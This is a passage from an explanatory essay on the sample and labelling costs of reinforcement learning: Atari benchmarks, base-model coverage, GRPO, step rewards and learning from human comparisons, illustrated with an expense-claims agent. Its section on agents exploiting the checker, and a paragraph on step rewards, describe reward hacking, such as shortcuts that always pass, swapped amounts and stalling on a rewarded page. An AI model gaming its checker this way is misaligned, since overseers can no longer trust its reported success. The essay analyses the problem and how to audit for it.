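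The exponential gap also depends on the problem having a tree structure. For finite problems in general, Sun and colleagues find only a polynomial gap, and they measured it against an older reinforcement learning bound that Azar and colleagues improved on in the same year.

Their experiments included Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright. An untrained network was unlikely to earn any reward in the 200 steps of an episode, and the reinforcement learning methods failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 trials. The imitation method learned quickly and finished 5.8 per cent above its expert. That expert was itself a network trained by reinforcement learning, so the exploration had already taken place during its training.

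### From years of play to two hours

Agents trained from random weights on video games give the clearest evidence of how many episodes reinforcement learning needs. In 2015, DQN, the first deep network to play a wide range of Atari games well, trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours of play. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) finds that the most ambitious projects then increased this 450-fold, to 90 billion frames per game, which would take a person nearly 50 years to play. A person would need tens of thousands of years to match the experience of OpenAI Five, which played the team strategy game Dota 2, or of the Go program AlphaGo, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023).

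People learn Atari games much faster than deep networks do. The professional tester whose scores serve as the human standard for Atari had about two hours of practice per game, and *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) cites evidence that people can match in minutes what deep networks took days of play to learn. But people bring prior knowledge to a new game, while networks trained from scratch start with random weights. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) compared people with an agent that builds an explicit theory of each game and uses it to plan what to explore. On 79 of 90 simple games, the agent's learning efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of human players.

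The Atari 100K benchmark gives an agent 100,000 actions, or 111 minutes, of practice, the same amount of time the tester had. It covers 26 games and scores agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the tester's score. The interquartile mean in the table is the average of the middle half of the scores.

| Agent | Play per game | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 925 hours | 0.96 (median) | *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* |
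| EfficientZero, 2021 | 1.85 hours | 1.16 (median) | *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* |
| BBF, 2023 | 1.85 hours | above 1 (interquartile mean) | Schwarzer and colleagues |
| EfficientZero V2, 2024 | 1.85 hours | 1.29 (median) | *EfficientZero V2* |
| DyMoDreamer, 2025 | 1.85 hours | 0.71 (median) | *DyMoDreamer* |
| MeanQ-BBF, 2026 | 1.85 hours | 0.96 (interquartile mean) | Feigenbaum and colleagues |

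*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which beat DQN's median score with a five-hundredth of the play, and *EfficientZero V2* (2024) improved on that result. Both systems learn a model of the game and use it to look ahead before choosing an action. BBF has no such model, but it gets more out of each frame by training on it many times. It updates its network eight times per action, whereas DQN updated once every four actions. This much repetition makes a network overfit to its early experience, so BBF periodically resets part of the network. It also trains the network to predict its own future internal states, which provides something to learn from even when the game gives no points.

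In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) ran BBF with only two updates per action to save computation, and it scored 0.84. Averaging the forecasts of five such networks raised the score to 0.96 but took eight times as much computation. A single network about as large as the five combined scored only 0.72 and took 14 times as much computation as the original.

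These scores overstate how close agents are to human learning in general, because the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still trained agents on 200 million frames per game for ten games from a more challenging set.

For the claims agent, 100,000 actions would take about 3,300 claims and cost 900 dollars, at 27 cents per claim. DQN's 200 million frames correspond to 50 million actions, which would take 1.7 million claims and cost 450,000 dollars. The smaller budget is probably too low for an agent that starts from random weights, because most of these games give points along the way, while a claim gives a single score after 30 steps.

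### What a fast simulator changes

A fast simulator removes most of the waiting. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) describes a method that trains on 100 million Atari frames, about 19 days of play, in 30 minutes. The method can match the median score of Rainbow, an older method that needs slightly fewer frames but takes about three days to train on each game.

Methods that learn from little play tend to need a lot of computation. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports that three recent agents took between 17 and 75 hours on one graphics card to train on less than two hours of Breakout. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports training times from about 4 hours per game for one agent to 150 for another. If episodes cost nearly nothing to run, using millions of them can cost less than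 using a computation-heavy method to learn from a few thousand.

A simulator doesn't reduce the number of episodes a method needs. It can start an episode from any state, which helps in games like Montezuma's Revenge, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that even this can't improve the worst-case rate when the effects of actions change between steps. An agent may also learn to rely on details of the simulator that the real system lacks.

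A physical robot can't run faster than real time. At 48 seconds per attempt, 20 million attempts would take one robot 30 years, not counting repairs.

When an agent learns with live users, its failures are also an expense, and regret is the right way to count them. Regret here is how many more claims the agent gets wrong while learning than the best policy would. With S = 1,000 screens, A = 50 clicks and K = 20 million claims, the lowest possible regret is of order √(SAK), or about a million claims. In a test copy of the expense system, those claims cost 27 cents each. In the live system, someone in the finance department would also have to find and correct them.

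## How starting from a pretrained model changes the episode count

An agent with random weights almost never files a correct claim by luck. A pretrained language model can already read a receipt, find the date field and match a taxi fare to a travel code, so a few of its first attempts may succeed. The fraction that succeed, p, largely determines how many episodes reinforcement learning needs.

### From step accuracy to success rate

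If an agent completes a claim with probability p, its first success takes an average of 1/p attempts. Suppose a claim has 30 steps, each step goes right with the same probability, independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the claim. Then p is the step accuracy to the power of 30, so modest differences in step accuracy between models become large differences in the number of attempts needed.

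| Accuracy per step | Success rate p | Attempts to first success | Cost at 27 cents each | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 1.4 | $0.36 | Almost none |
| 95% | 21% | 5 | $1.26 | 2% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 24 | $6.40 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.12% | 810 | $220 | 98% |
| 70% | 0.002% | 44,000 | $12,000 | Over 99.9% |

An agent that can undo its mistakes would do better than this.

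The last column matters because popular training methods compare attempts within a group. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the agent makes several attempts at the same claim, often 16, and the checker scores each one. Training subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group. At p = 0.01, all 16 fail 85 per cent of the time, and the agent would need 230 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

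Groups in which every attempt succeeds are just as useless. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better final results when they left out of each batch any group whose attempts all succeeded or all failed. Permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90 per cent of the time also helped.

An average success rate can be misleading. A rate of 10 per cent might mean that the agent has a one-in-ten chance on every claim, or that it always gets simple taxi claims right and every other claim wrong. In the second case, the attempts in each group all succeed or all fail, so they provide no training signal. A developer therefore needs to measure p for each claim.

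Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied the starting success rate directly. The task was to produce a specific film quotation, with a pass-or-fail reward. In one condition, they first fine-tuned the models on quotations, a fifth of which were the target. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

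| Model | Without examples | With examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |

Even the model that started at 3.52 per cent made no visible progress for about 40 updates. The models also differ in other ways, so the middle column alone doesn't prove that the starting rate caused the difference. The comparison across each row is stronger evidence because it uses the same model twice.

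### Coverage by the base model

Theorists call this property of the starting model *coverage*. Foster and colleagues, in their paper on the role of the base model, define it as the largest value of

π\*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

over all prompts x and responses y, where π\* is the policy that training aims for and π_base is the starting model. If there is only one right way to file a claim, and the starting model finds it once in 100 attempts, the ratio is about 100. A high value therefore means poor coverage.

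Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage increases computation. Unless an algorithm requests scores for a sizeable share of all possible responses, it has to draw roughly as many responses as the coverage ratio, up to a cap that depends on how far training may move the model from its starting point. Their algorithm can keep the number of scores small even when coverage is poor, because it draws pairs of responses from the base model and requests scores only when a pair differs enough from those it has already scored. Ordinary methods, which request a score for whatever the current model produces, also need more scores when coverage is poor.

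The distinction matters if the company pays a person 50 cents to score each claim. It would still pay 27 cents for every draft, but would buy scores only for the drafts that add something new. The proof assumes that the rewards are a linear function of known features, and nobody knows those features in advance for an expense form.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how the starting success rate combines with the accuracy the developer wants. In their model each prompt has one correct response, and training adjusts only the network's last layer. The number of scored attempts is then of order

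(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

where α is the base model's chance of producing the correct response, ε is the permitted failure rate and γ measures how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. With ε at 0.05, the sum in brackets is 120 for α = 0.01, 30 for α = 0.1 and 22 for α = 0.5. So raising the starting rate from 1 to 10 per cent cuts the cost by three quarters, while going on to 50 per cent saves only about another quarter of what remains.

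This guarantee covers only prompts on which the base model has a reasonable chance of success. On the others, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response, as it does for the combination lock. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's simulation, prompts that started with almost no chance of success still had almost none throughout training on final outcomes. An agent that never gets a claim with a shared hotel bill right could improve on everything else and still fail on those claims.

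General measures of a model's quality may not reveal such gaps. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed, and that cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, can be a poor guide to whether it will. A developer choosing between two base models would learn more by running each a few hundred times on real claims.

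### When the agent has the skills but never finishes

A model may be able to read receipts, choose account codes and attach documents, yet never do all three correctly in one expense claim. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separately measures how often a model completes the whole task and how well it performs each part when someone sets up the rest. In experiments on artificial tasks with three small models, some versions that had mastered every part did not improve under reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions made reinforcement learning effective.

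Which training to pay for depends on where the agent fails. An agent that misreads foreign receipts needs training on receipts, but one that handles each part well and loses track halfway through the task may need only a few complete demonstrations.

Qu's distinction also helps with a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. Some experiments found that a base model, given enough attempts, solves most of the problems that its trained version solves on the first try. In others, models learned to combine two skills they had previously used only separately. Qu argues that the answer depends on the state of the model before training. Even if training only made a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, that would be valuable to a company filing claims, because its staff could use an agent that is right 19 times in 20 but not one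 that is right once in 20.

### How little information a score carries

A pass-or-fail score reaches its limit of one bit only when success and failure are equally likely. In general it carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. If the task has a single correct answer, seeing that answer conveys −log₂ p bits, which is large when the agent would rarely have found it.

| Success rate | Bits from a score | Bits from seeing the answer |
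|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Scores look competitive in the lower half of the table, but much of the training may happen in the upper half. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, an agent that starts with a success rate of one in 100,000 spends most of its training where scores provide almost no information. Progress there is also erratic, because many batches contain no successes and one lucky attempt can dominate the next update.

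Reinforcement learning compares even worse with pretraining per token, since a long attempt earns only one score. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that ordinary pretraining supplies about 3 bits per token for most of the training run. As a rough check, it notes that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage in its weights per token of training text. Reasoning models at the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a score, so they received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For agents on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the essay's guess is a million tokens per attempt, or less than one bit per million tokens.

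The essay presents these figures as upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Partial credit could raise the limit on learning from scores, and much of the text that supplies 3 bits per token is of little use. The essay tentatively suggests that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks in training but adds little breadth elsewhere.

An experiment on small adapters fits the low figures. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter for each weight matrix. The adapter's size depends on its *rank*. Low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind full fine-tuning in supervised training on large datasets, but even rank 1, the smallest possible, matched it in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

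The researchers had expected this because the scores carry fewer bits of information than even a small adapter has parameters. They trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At no more than one bit per attempt, the scores carried at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for their 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predicts that a small adapter could reproduce that result too.

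### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning on language models often brings large gains within tens to thousands of updates, which is much faster than you would expect from the amount of information in the scores alone. One explanation is that a score is about exactly what the developer wants, while most of the information in supervised training is about something else.

If the claims agent writes 15,000 tokens per claim, at 3 bits per token, a recorded claim carries about 45,000 bits. Nearly all of them describe wording. The agent's 30 choices of action account for only about 100 bits, and recording whether the finished claim is right takes one bit.

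The other reason is that a pretrained model is already close to the behaviour the developer wants. A few bits of information can select one of several ways of working it already has, but could not teach it to read. The adapter result is consistent with this explanation as well as with the bit count, since a small adapter would be enough for a small change.

The bit count explains why training from random weights takes so many episodes, why an agent at p = 0.01 learns slowly and why long episodes raise the cost of training. Only the reply explains why training speeds up so sharply once some attempts succeed. On both accounts, an agent that never succeeds is unlikely to learn, so both recommend first raising p by some other means.

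Information per token is also a poor measure of human effort. In the Thinking Machines experiment, people had to supply about 10,000 problems with known answers, and the checker scored 320,000 attempts at them without further help. Low information per token increases computing costs, but it increases labeling costs only if a person scores each attempt.

### What large training runs have measured

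Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how performance on mathematics problems grows with computation. They found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C hours of computation, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the number of hours the model takes to make half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, roughly the value for the researchers' own recipe, the model has made 80 per cent of the gain at twice C_mid and 94 per cent at four times C_mid, so computation beyond that adds very little.

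Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and the second half closely followed the prediction. A developer could therefore run a short trial, estimate the ceiling and stop if the ceiling is too low.

Some seemingly minor details changed the ceiling. For example, computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Methods that looked best in short runs sometimes had lower ceilings, so comparing early scores can lead to choosing the wrong method.

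Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed total number of attempts, which equals the problems per batch times the attempts per problem times the number of updates. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments with three base models, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of runs, 512 attempts per problem did better than 2,048. More attempts per problem made the model more reliable on easy problems and led to rare successes, missed with fewer attempts, on hard problems that it had solved at most once in 16 tries.

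Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when the total batch stayed the same. The two results may be compatible, because Cheng and colleagues tested a far wider range and much larger batches.

Groups of 512 attempts suit mathematics problems, where an attempt is just text. For the claims agent, making 512 attempts at each of 32 claims would cost about $4,400 per update. Raising the success rate p first, so that groups of 16 contain both successes and failures, would usually be cheaper.

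There is less evidence on longer agent tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiments on software bugs, reinforcement learning barely improved either student, even though one started above 10 per cent, so a starting rate that high doesn't guarantee quick progress.

Training on very few problems can give misleading results. Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards, which were unrelated to whether the answers were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics tests after training on only 100 mathematics prompts. OLMo 3, trained the same way, fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers think that a narrow set of prompts pushes a model towards the answers it already tends to give, which helps only if those are usually right. A company that trains on a few dozen claims and sees an improvement could repeat the run with random scores to find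 out whether its checker contributed to the improvement.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A checker can also make up for a low starting success rate by giving partial credit, for example one point for the right dates and another for the right account codes. Clay and colleagues trained a model on one competition problem that it initially solved in 3.9 per cent of attempts. Pass-or-fail rewards raised the success rate to only 10.2 per cent. When a language model also gave credit for five intermediate results, the rate reached 92.2 per cent. The researchers had built accurate rewards for that problem and tested the model on it, so this result is close to the best case.

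Theory suggests that step rewards are essential in some tasks and unnecessary in others. They are essential for the combination lock, which becomes easy to open once something confirms each digit. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu similarly prove that the number of queries a language model needs no longer grows exponentially with response length if the checker can confirm after every token that the response is still correct.

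Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show when final scores are enough. They consider a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with only a total score, and fit a formula that divides each total among the steps. The error in the estimated return of a new policy is then of order

√(H³ × C × log|𝓡| / n),

where n is the number of episodes, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward formulas and C is the most that the new policy favours any state and action compared with the recorded data. Step scores would improve on this by at most some power of H. For 30 steps that could still be a large factor, since H³ is 27,000, but it isn't exponential.

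The result relies on different episodes passing through the same states. If hundreds of recorded claims reach the review page by different routes, their totals together show how much the steps before and after that page contribute. But a language model that keeps its whole history in view never returns to exactly the same state. Jia and colleagues note that C then has to cover whole trajectories, which can make it exponentially larger. An agent that sees only the current screen would fit the theory better.

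Those recordings exist before training starts. When an agent has to explore for itself, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, find that it can usually learn from final scores in polynomially many episodes if a single well-chosen dataset could cover every state the candidate policies reach. But they construct a two-step task in which learning from final scores takes exponentially many episodes in the number of reward features, while learning from step scores does not.

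A developer can produce step rewards without human labels by letting the agent finish the claim several times from each step and counting the successes. Running 16 continuations from each of 30 steps takes 480 partial runs and costs roughly 65 dollars per claim. Jia and colleagues show that the right reward is the *advantage*, which is how much an action raises the chance of success above what the policy would normally achieve from that state. Using the chance of success itself as the reward can lead to a worse policy. For example, if the review page has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a correct claim and the agent earns 0.9 for every step it spends there, it may earn more by staying than by submitting.

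Partial credit can also reward work that the model never finishes. Clay and colleagues had trained one version of their model to avoid the correct answer to the competition problem. With step rewards, its average score rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

### When the agent exploits the checker

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that passes the checker. In Clay and colleagues' quotation task, a response passed if it contained the quotation anywhere, so the researchers penalized length to stop the model from rambling until it happened to include the right words. Similarly, an expenses checker that compares only totals would pass a claim with the hotel and airfare amounts swapped.

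A faulty checker does more harm when the success rate p is low. Suppose it wrongly passes 2 per cent of incorrect claims. At p = 0.01, 10,000 attempts produce 100 correct claims and 198 incorrect ones that pass, so two thirds of the claims that training reinforces are wrong. At p = 0.5, the share is 2 per cent. That share can grow later if the agent finds a shortcut that always passes and takes fewer steps than reaching a correct claim.

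Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which discourages extreme shortcuts. But Cheng and colleagues found that on hard problems the penalty, together with a bonus for varied output, made training unstable, so they removed both.

People therefore have to read some of the claims that pass. If a clerk earning 50 dollars an hour needs two minutes per claim, auditing 200 of them costs about 330 dollars and has an 87 per cent chance of catching a shortcut that appears in 1 per cent of passing claims. An engineer then has to close the loophole, and the agent may have to repeat part of its training. Ten such audits would cost 3,300 dollars before any repairs, compared with 4,200 dollars for the 280 demonstrations in the cloning example.

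## Learning from comparisons and ratings

A program can check that a claim's amounts match the receipts, but it may not be able to check whether a dinner was with a client, which the employee who was there knows. People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves, because they only have to recognise a good result, not find the steps that lead to it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person would find it very hard to work out the torque on each joint, but can easily see which of two short clips looks more like a backflip. More recently, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a dataset of 6,858 website comparisons. Users of a public site for comparing models described a website they wanted, two unnamed models each built one, and the users voted for the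 one they preferred. They didn't have to write any code to vote.

### From choices to scores

The *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each output has a score r, and that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

For an agent, the score of an episode represents its return. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is one half when their scores are equal, and it rises with A's advantage, r_A − r_B. The table shows how many independent comparisons of the same two outputs are needed for a 95 per cent chance that the majority is right.

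| Advantage of the better output | Chance that one person prefers it | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | About 270 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 43 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 |

When the advantage is small, halving it quadruples the number of comparisons needed. At the earlier estimate of 83 cents each, 270 comparisons cost about $220 and three cost about $2.50.

The scale of the scores depends on the judges. A judge who picks a correct claim over a wrong one 95 per cent of the time is choosing as if their scores were about 3 apart, and one who does so 73 per cent of the time as if they were 1 apart. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes models that multiply the difference in scores by each annotator's own reliability parameter. When two options have similar scores, one label from an annotator who is twice as reliable as another is worth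 about four of the other's labels.

### Reward models and direct tuning

Developers usually ask about many different pairs, rather than asking 270 people about the same one, and fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts the score of any output. Training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the person's choice. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model as its checker.

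In Christiano and colleagues' version, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards the network predicts for its steps. Comparisons of whole clips therefore produce a reward for every step, which helps with credit assignment. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the notation of *Balancing the Budget*, it minimises the average of

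−log σ( β × [ log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) ] ),

where y_w is the response the person preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, π is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), so DPO treats β log(π / π_ref) as the score of a response. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the model predicts a 50 per cent chance for each response. Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses have 200 tokens. Making each token of the preferred response about 5 per cent more likely, and each token of the other about 5 per cent less likely, raises the predicted preference to 88 per cent.

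DPO is cheaper to run because it needs no new episodes during training, but it can learn only from the recorded pairs. A reward model can also score attempts that nobody has seen. Neither method solves the cold-start problem. *Balancing the Budget* found that DPO barely improved small base models that had not first trained on some demonstrations.

### What an hour of comparisons can teach

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons, less than an hour of work, did nearly as well as agents trained by reinforcement learning with the true reward. Training an agent to do a backflip took 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves.

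Seven Atari games needed more labels, 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results were mixed. The agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but with human labels it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the Ant robot, human labels worked better than perfect labels computed from the true reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped.

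The agent still needed far more experience than people saw, as the comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of its interactions. In the driving game Enduro, it learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, or more than 18 hours of play at 60 frames a second. Training on one Atari game cost about 25 dollars in computing, and 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. For the claims agent, the episodes could easily cost more than the labels. At 83 cents each, 700 comparisons would cost about 580 dollars, while 50,000 episodes at 27 cents each would cost 13,500 dollars.

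More recent robot experiments use similar numbers of labels. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people gave a total of 500 comparisons for each of two simulated robot-arm tasks. On one task, opening a door, a policy trained on these comparisons did significantly better than every earlier method in the test.

Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, while for longer clips the time per comparison grew in proportion to clip length. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which comparison time was proportional to length.

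### Choosing which pairs to show

A label adds almost nothing if the reward model can already predict it, so pairs with a wide gap can be less useful than the Bradley–Terry table suggests, even though people judge them reliably. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs that are nearly tied, because they are the most ambiguous. The paper also proves a guarantee on the number of labels that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, whereas many earlier guarantees assume the worst case.

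Both recommendations are partly right. Comparing two nearly tied claims is a waste of time if they are almost identical, but much more useful if they are very different. If one claim lacks a receipt and the other has a wrong account code, the answer shows which fault the company minds more.

A standard calculation shows the trade-off for a single fault. Suppose the reward model has to learn how much each missing receipt matters, and the developer chooses how many receipts are missing from the worse claim. The information in one comparison is then proportional to

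u² × P × (1 − P),

where u is the better claim's advantage and P is the chance that the judge prefers it. By this measure, a comparison at an advantage of 2 is worth about 42 comparisons at 0.2. The best advantage is about 2.4, and beyond that the answers become too predictable. A developer should therefore look for pairs in which the judge can see a clear difference but the reward model can't predict the judge's choice.

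Finding such pairs automatically is harder. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Later methods keep better track of what is still uncertain. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrowed the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs players with similar results in each round. Their method also estimates how informative each possible pairing would be. With few labels, it beat all the other methods they tested, including random pairing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each response's quality and the uncertainty in that estimate, and uses both to pick the next pair.

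According to the statistical survey, many of these methods rely on a simplified approximation of the reward model, and researchers have not fully studied how well this approximation works for deep networks. A developer who chooses pairs automatically could also label some random pairs to check whether the selection helps.

### Coverage and the cost of a lucky win

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, calculate how accurate a reward model becomes after n comparisons. They assume that the true score is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the outputs of a language model's second-to-last layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the fitted weights satisfies

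‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_Σ ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where θ\* is the true set of weights, θ̂ is the fitted set and C is a constant. With C set to one and the confidence term left out, 100 features and an error of 0.05 would require 40,000 comparisons.

The subscript Σ means that an error in a feature's weight counts only to the extent that the compared outputs differed in that feature. If every claim that people saw had all its receipts, the comparisons contain no information about missing receipts, and the bound allows any error in that feature's weight, however many comparisons there are.

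Zhu and colleagues prove that this can harm the agent even when the reward model fits the data as well as possible. For any number of comparisons, there is a problem in which an agent that always picks the highest-scoring option falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy on average. This happens because some options rarely appear in the data. Suppose one claim among thousands used an odd shortcut and happened to win its only comparison. The reward model may then give the shortcut a very high score, and the agent will start using it on every claim.

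The solution is *pessimism*, which means subtracting more from a score when less data supports it. With this correction, the gap shrinks in proportion to √(d / n), as long as the comparisons cover good behaviour well enough. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty many developers already use for moving away from the starting model can serve the same purpose.

### Counting labels and episodes separately

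A comparison contains less information than a numerical score, so you might expect reinforcement learning from comparisons to need many more episodes. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that it often doesn't. Their method places a layer between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The agent runs one episode at random, which becomes the fixed reference.
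2. The layer keeps a set of all the reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far.
3. When the algorithm asks for the score of a new episode, the layer checks whether these functions nearly agree on how much better it is than the reference. If they do, it returns that figure and nobody has to answer anything.
4. If they disagree, people compare the episode with the reference several times. The layer converts the share of wins into a score and discards the reward functions that don't fit.

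The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with a numerical reward. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how complicated the reward is, not on the number of episodes.

That doesn't guarantee that the number of comparisons is small. In the version where people compare single steps, and with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound on comparisons is of order

d² / (α² ε²),

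where d measures the complexity of the reward, ε is the permitted gap and α describes the judges. For the expense system with 1,000 screens and 50 clicks, whose effects can change between steps, the bound on episodes is 600 million, as before. If the reward for every click on every screen is a separate unknown, d is 50,000, and the bound is a trillion comparisons even before the factor for the judges. If ten features determine the reward, it falls to 40,000, while the bound on episodes stays the same.

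The factor for the judges is 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the possible range of advantages. The factor is about 26 if scores differ by at most 1, but about 490 million if they can differ by 10. The curve is nearly flat at a difference of 10, so people choose the better option almost every time and their answers contain little information about how much better it is.

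A judge who never makes a mistake is even harder to learn from. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that in some problems, no number of answers from such a judge can identify the best policy. For example, the answers might show that a perfect claim is better than a half-finished one, which is better than an empty one. They would not show whether the agent should choose a guaranteed half-finished claim or an even chance of a perfect claim or an empty one. This problem doesn't arise when each claim is simply right or wrong.

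The researchers also have a method that builds the comparisons into the learning algorithm itself. For comparisons of whole episodes, the number of labels it needs grows linearly with the reward's complexity instead of cubically, but also depends on how complicated the environment is.

Ranking several outputs at once can also save labels. In theory, ranking K episodes together reduces the number of questions by a factor of up to about K. Wang, Liu and Jin suspect that this saving is partly an artefact of the mathematical assumption that the pairs within one person's ranking are independent judgements.

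### Comparing long episodes

A two-second clip is easy to judge, but a recording of an agent's work on a computer can be much longer. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on 850 recordings of people doing computer tasks, which average about 12 minutes each. Watching two of them at normal speed takes about 24 minutes, which costs about 20 dollars if the viewer is paid 50 dollars an hour. The important difference between two recordings may also be small. Annotators designed the tasks in pairs, so that doing one when asked for the other would be a misunderstanding, a harmful side effect or a critical mistake. Submitting a claim instead of saving it as a draft would be a similar error.

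Expert comparisons can take longer than that. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers, each trained for two hours, compared pairs of plans and programs for testing agents. They judged five aspects of quality in each case. A case took 68 minutes on average, which comes to about 57 dollars at the same wage.

Asking a narrow question can keep the work manageable. *RideWay* (2026) shows people two successful episodes of the same task, which a pass/fail score could not separate, and asks only which one took fewer detours, with ties allowed. *PADMÉ* (2026) also has people judge one named criterion at a time, so a conversation in which the agent failed the task can still win. Its annotators can open the agent's list of tools and the policy it had to follow. For agents that write research reports, *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) has people choose between finished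 reports and vote individual steps up or down.

Comparisons are particularly useful while the agent is still bad at the task. If the agent gets 1 per cent of claims right, only about 2 per cent of random pairs contain one right and one wrong claim. Nearly all the rest contain two wrong claims, which would get the same pass/fail score, but a person can still prefer a claim with one wrong code to a claim with five.

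### Models as judges

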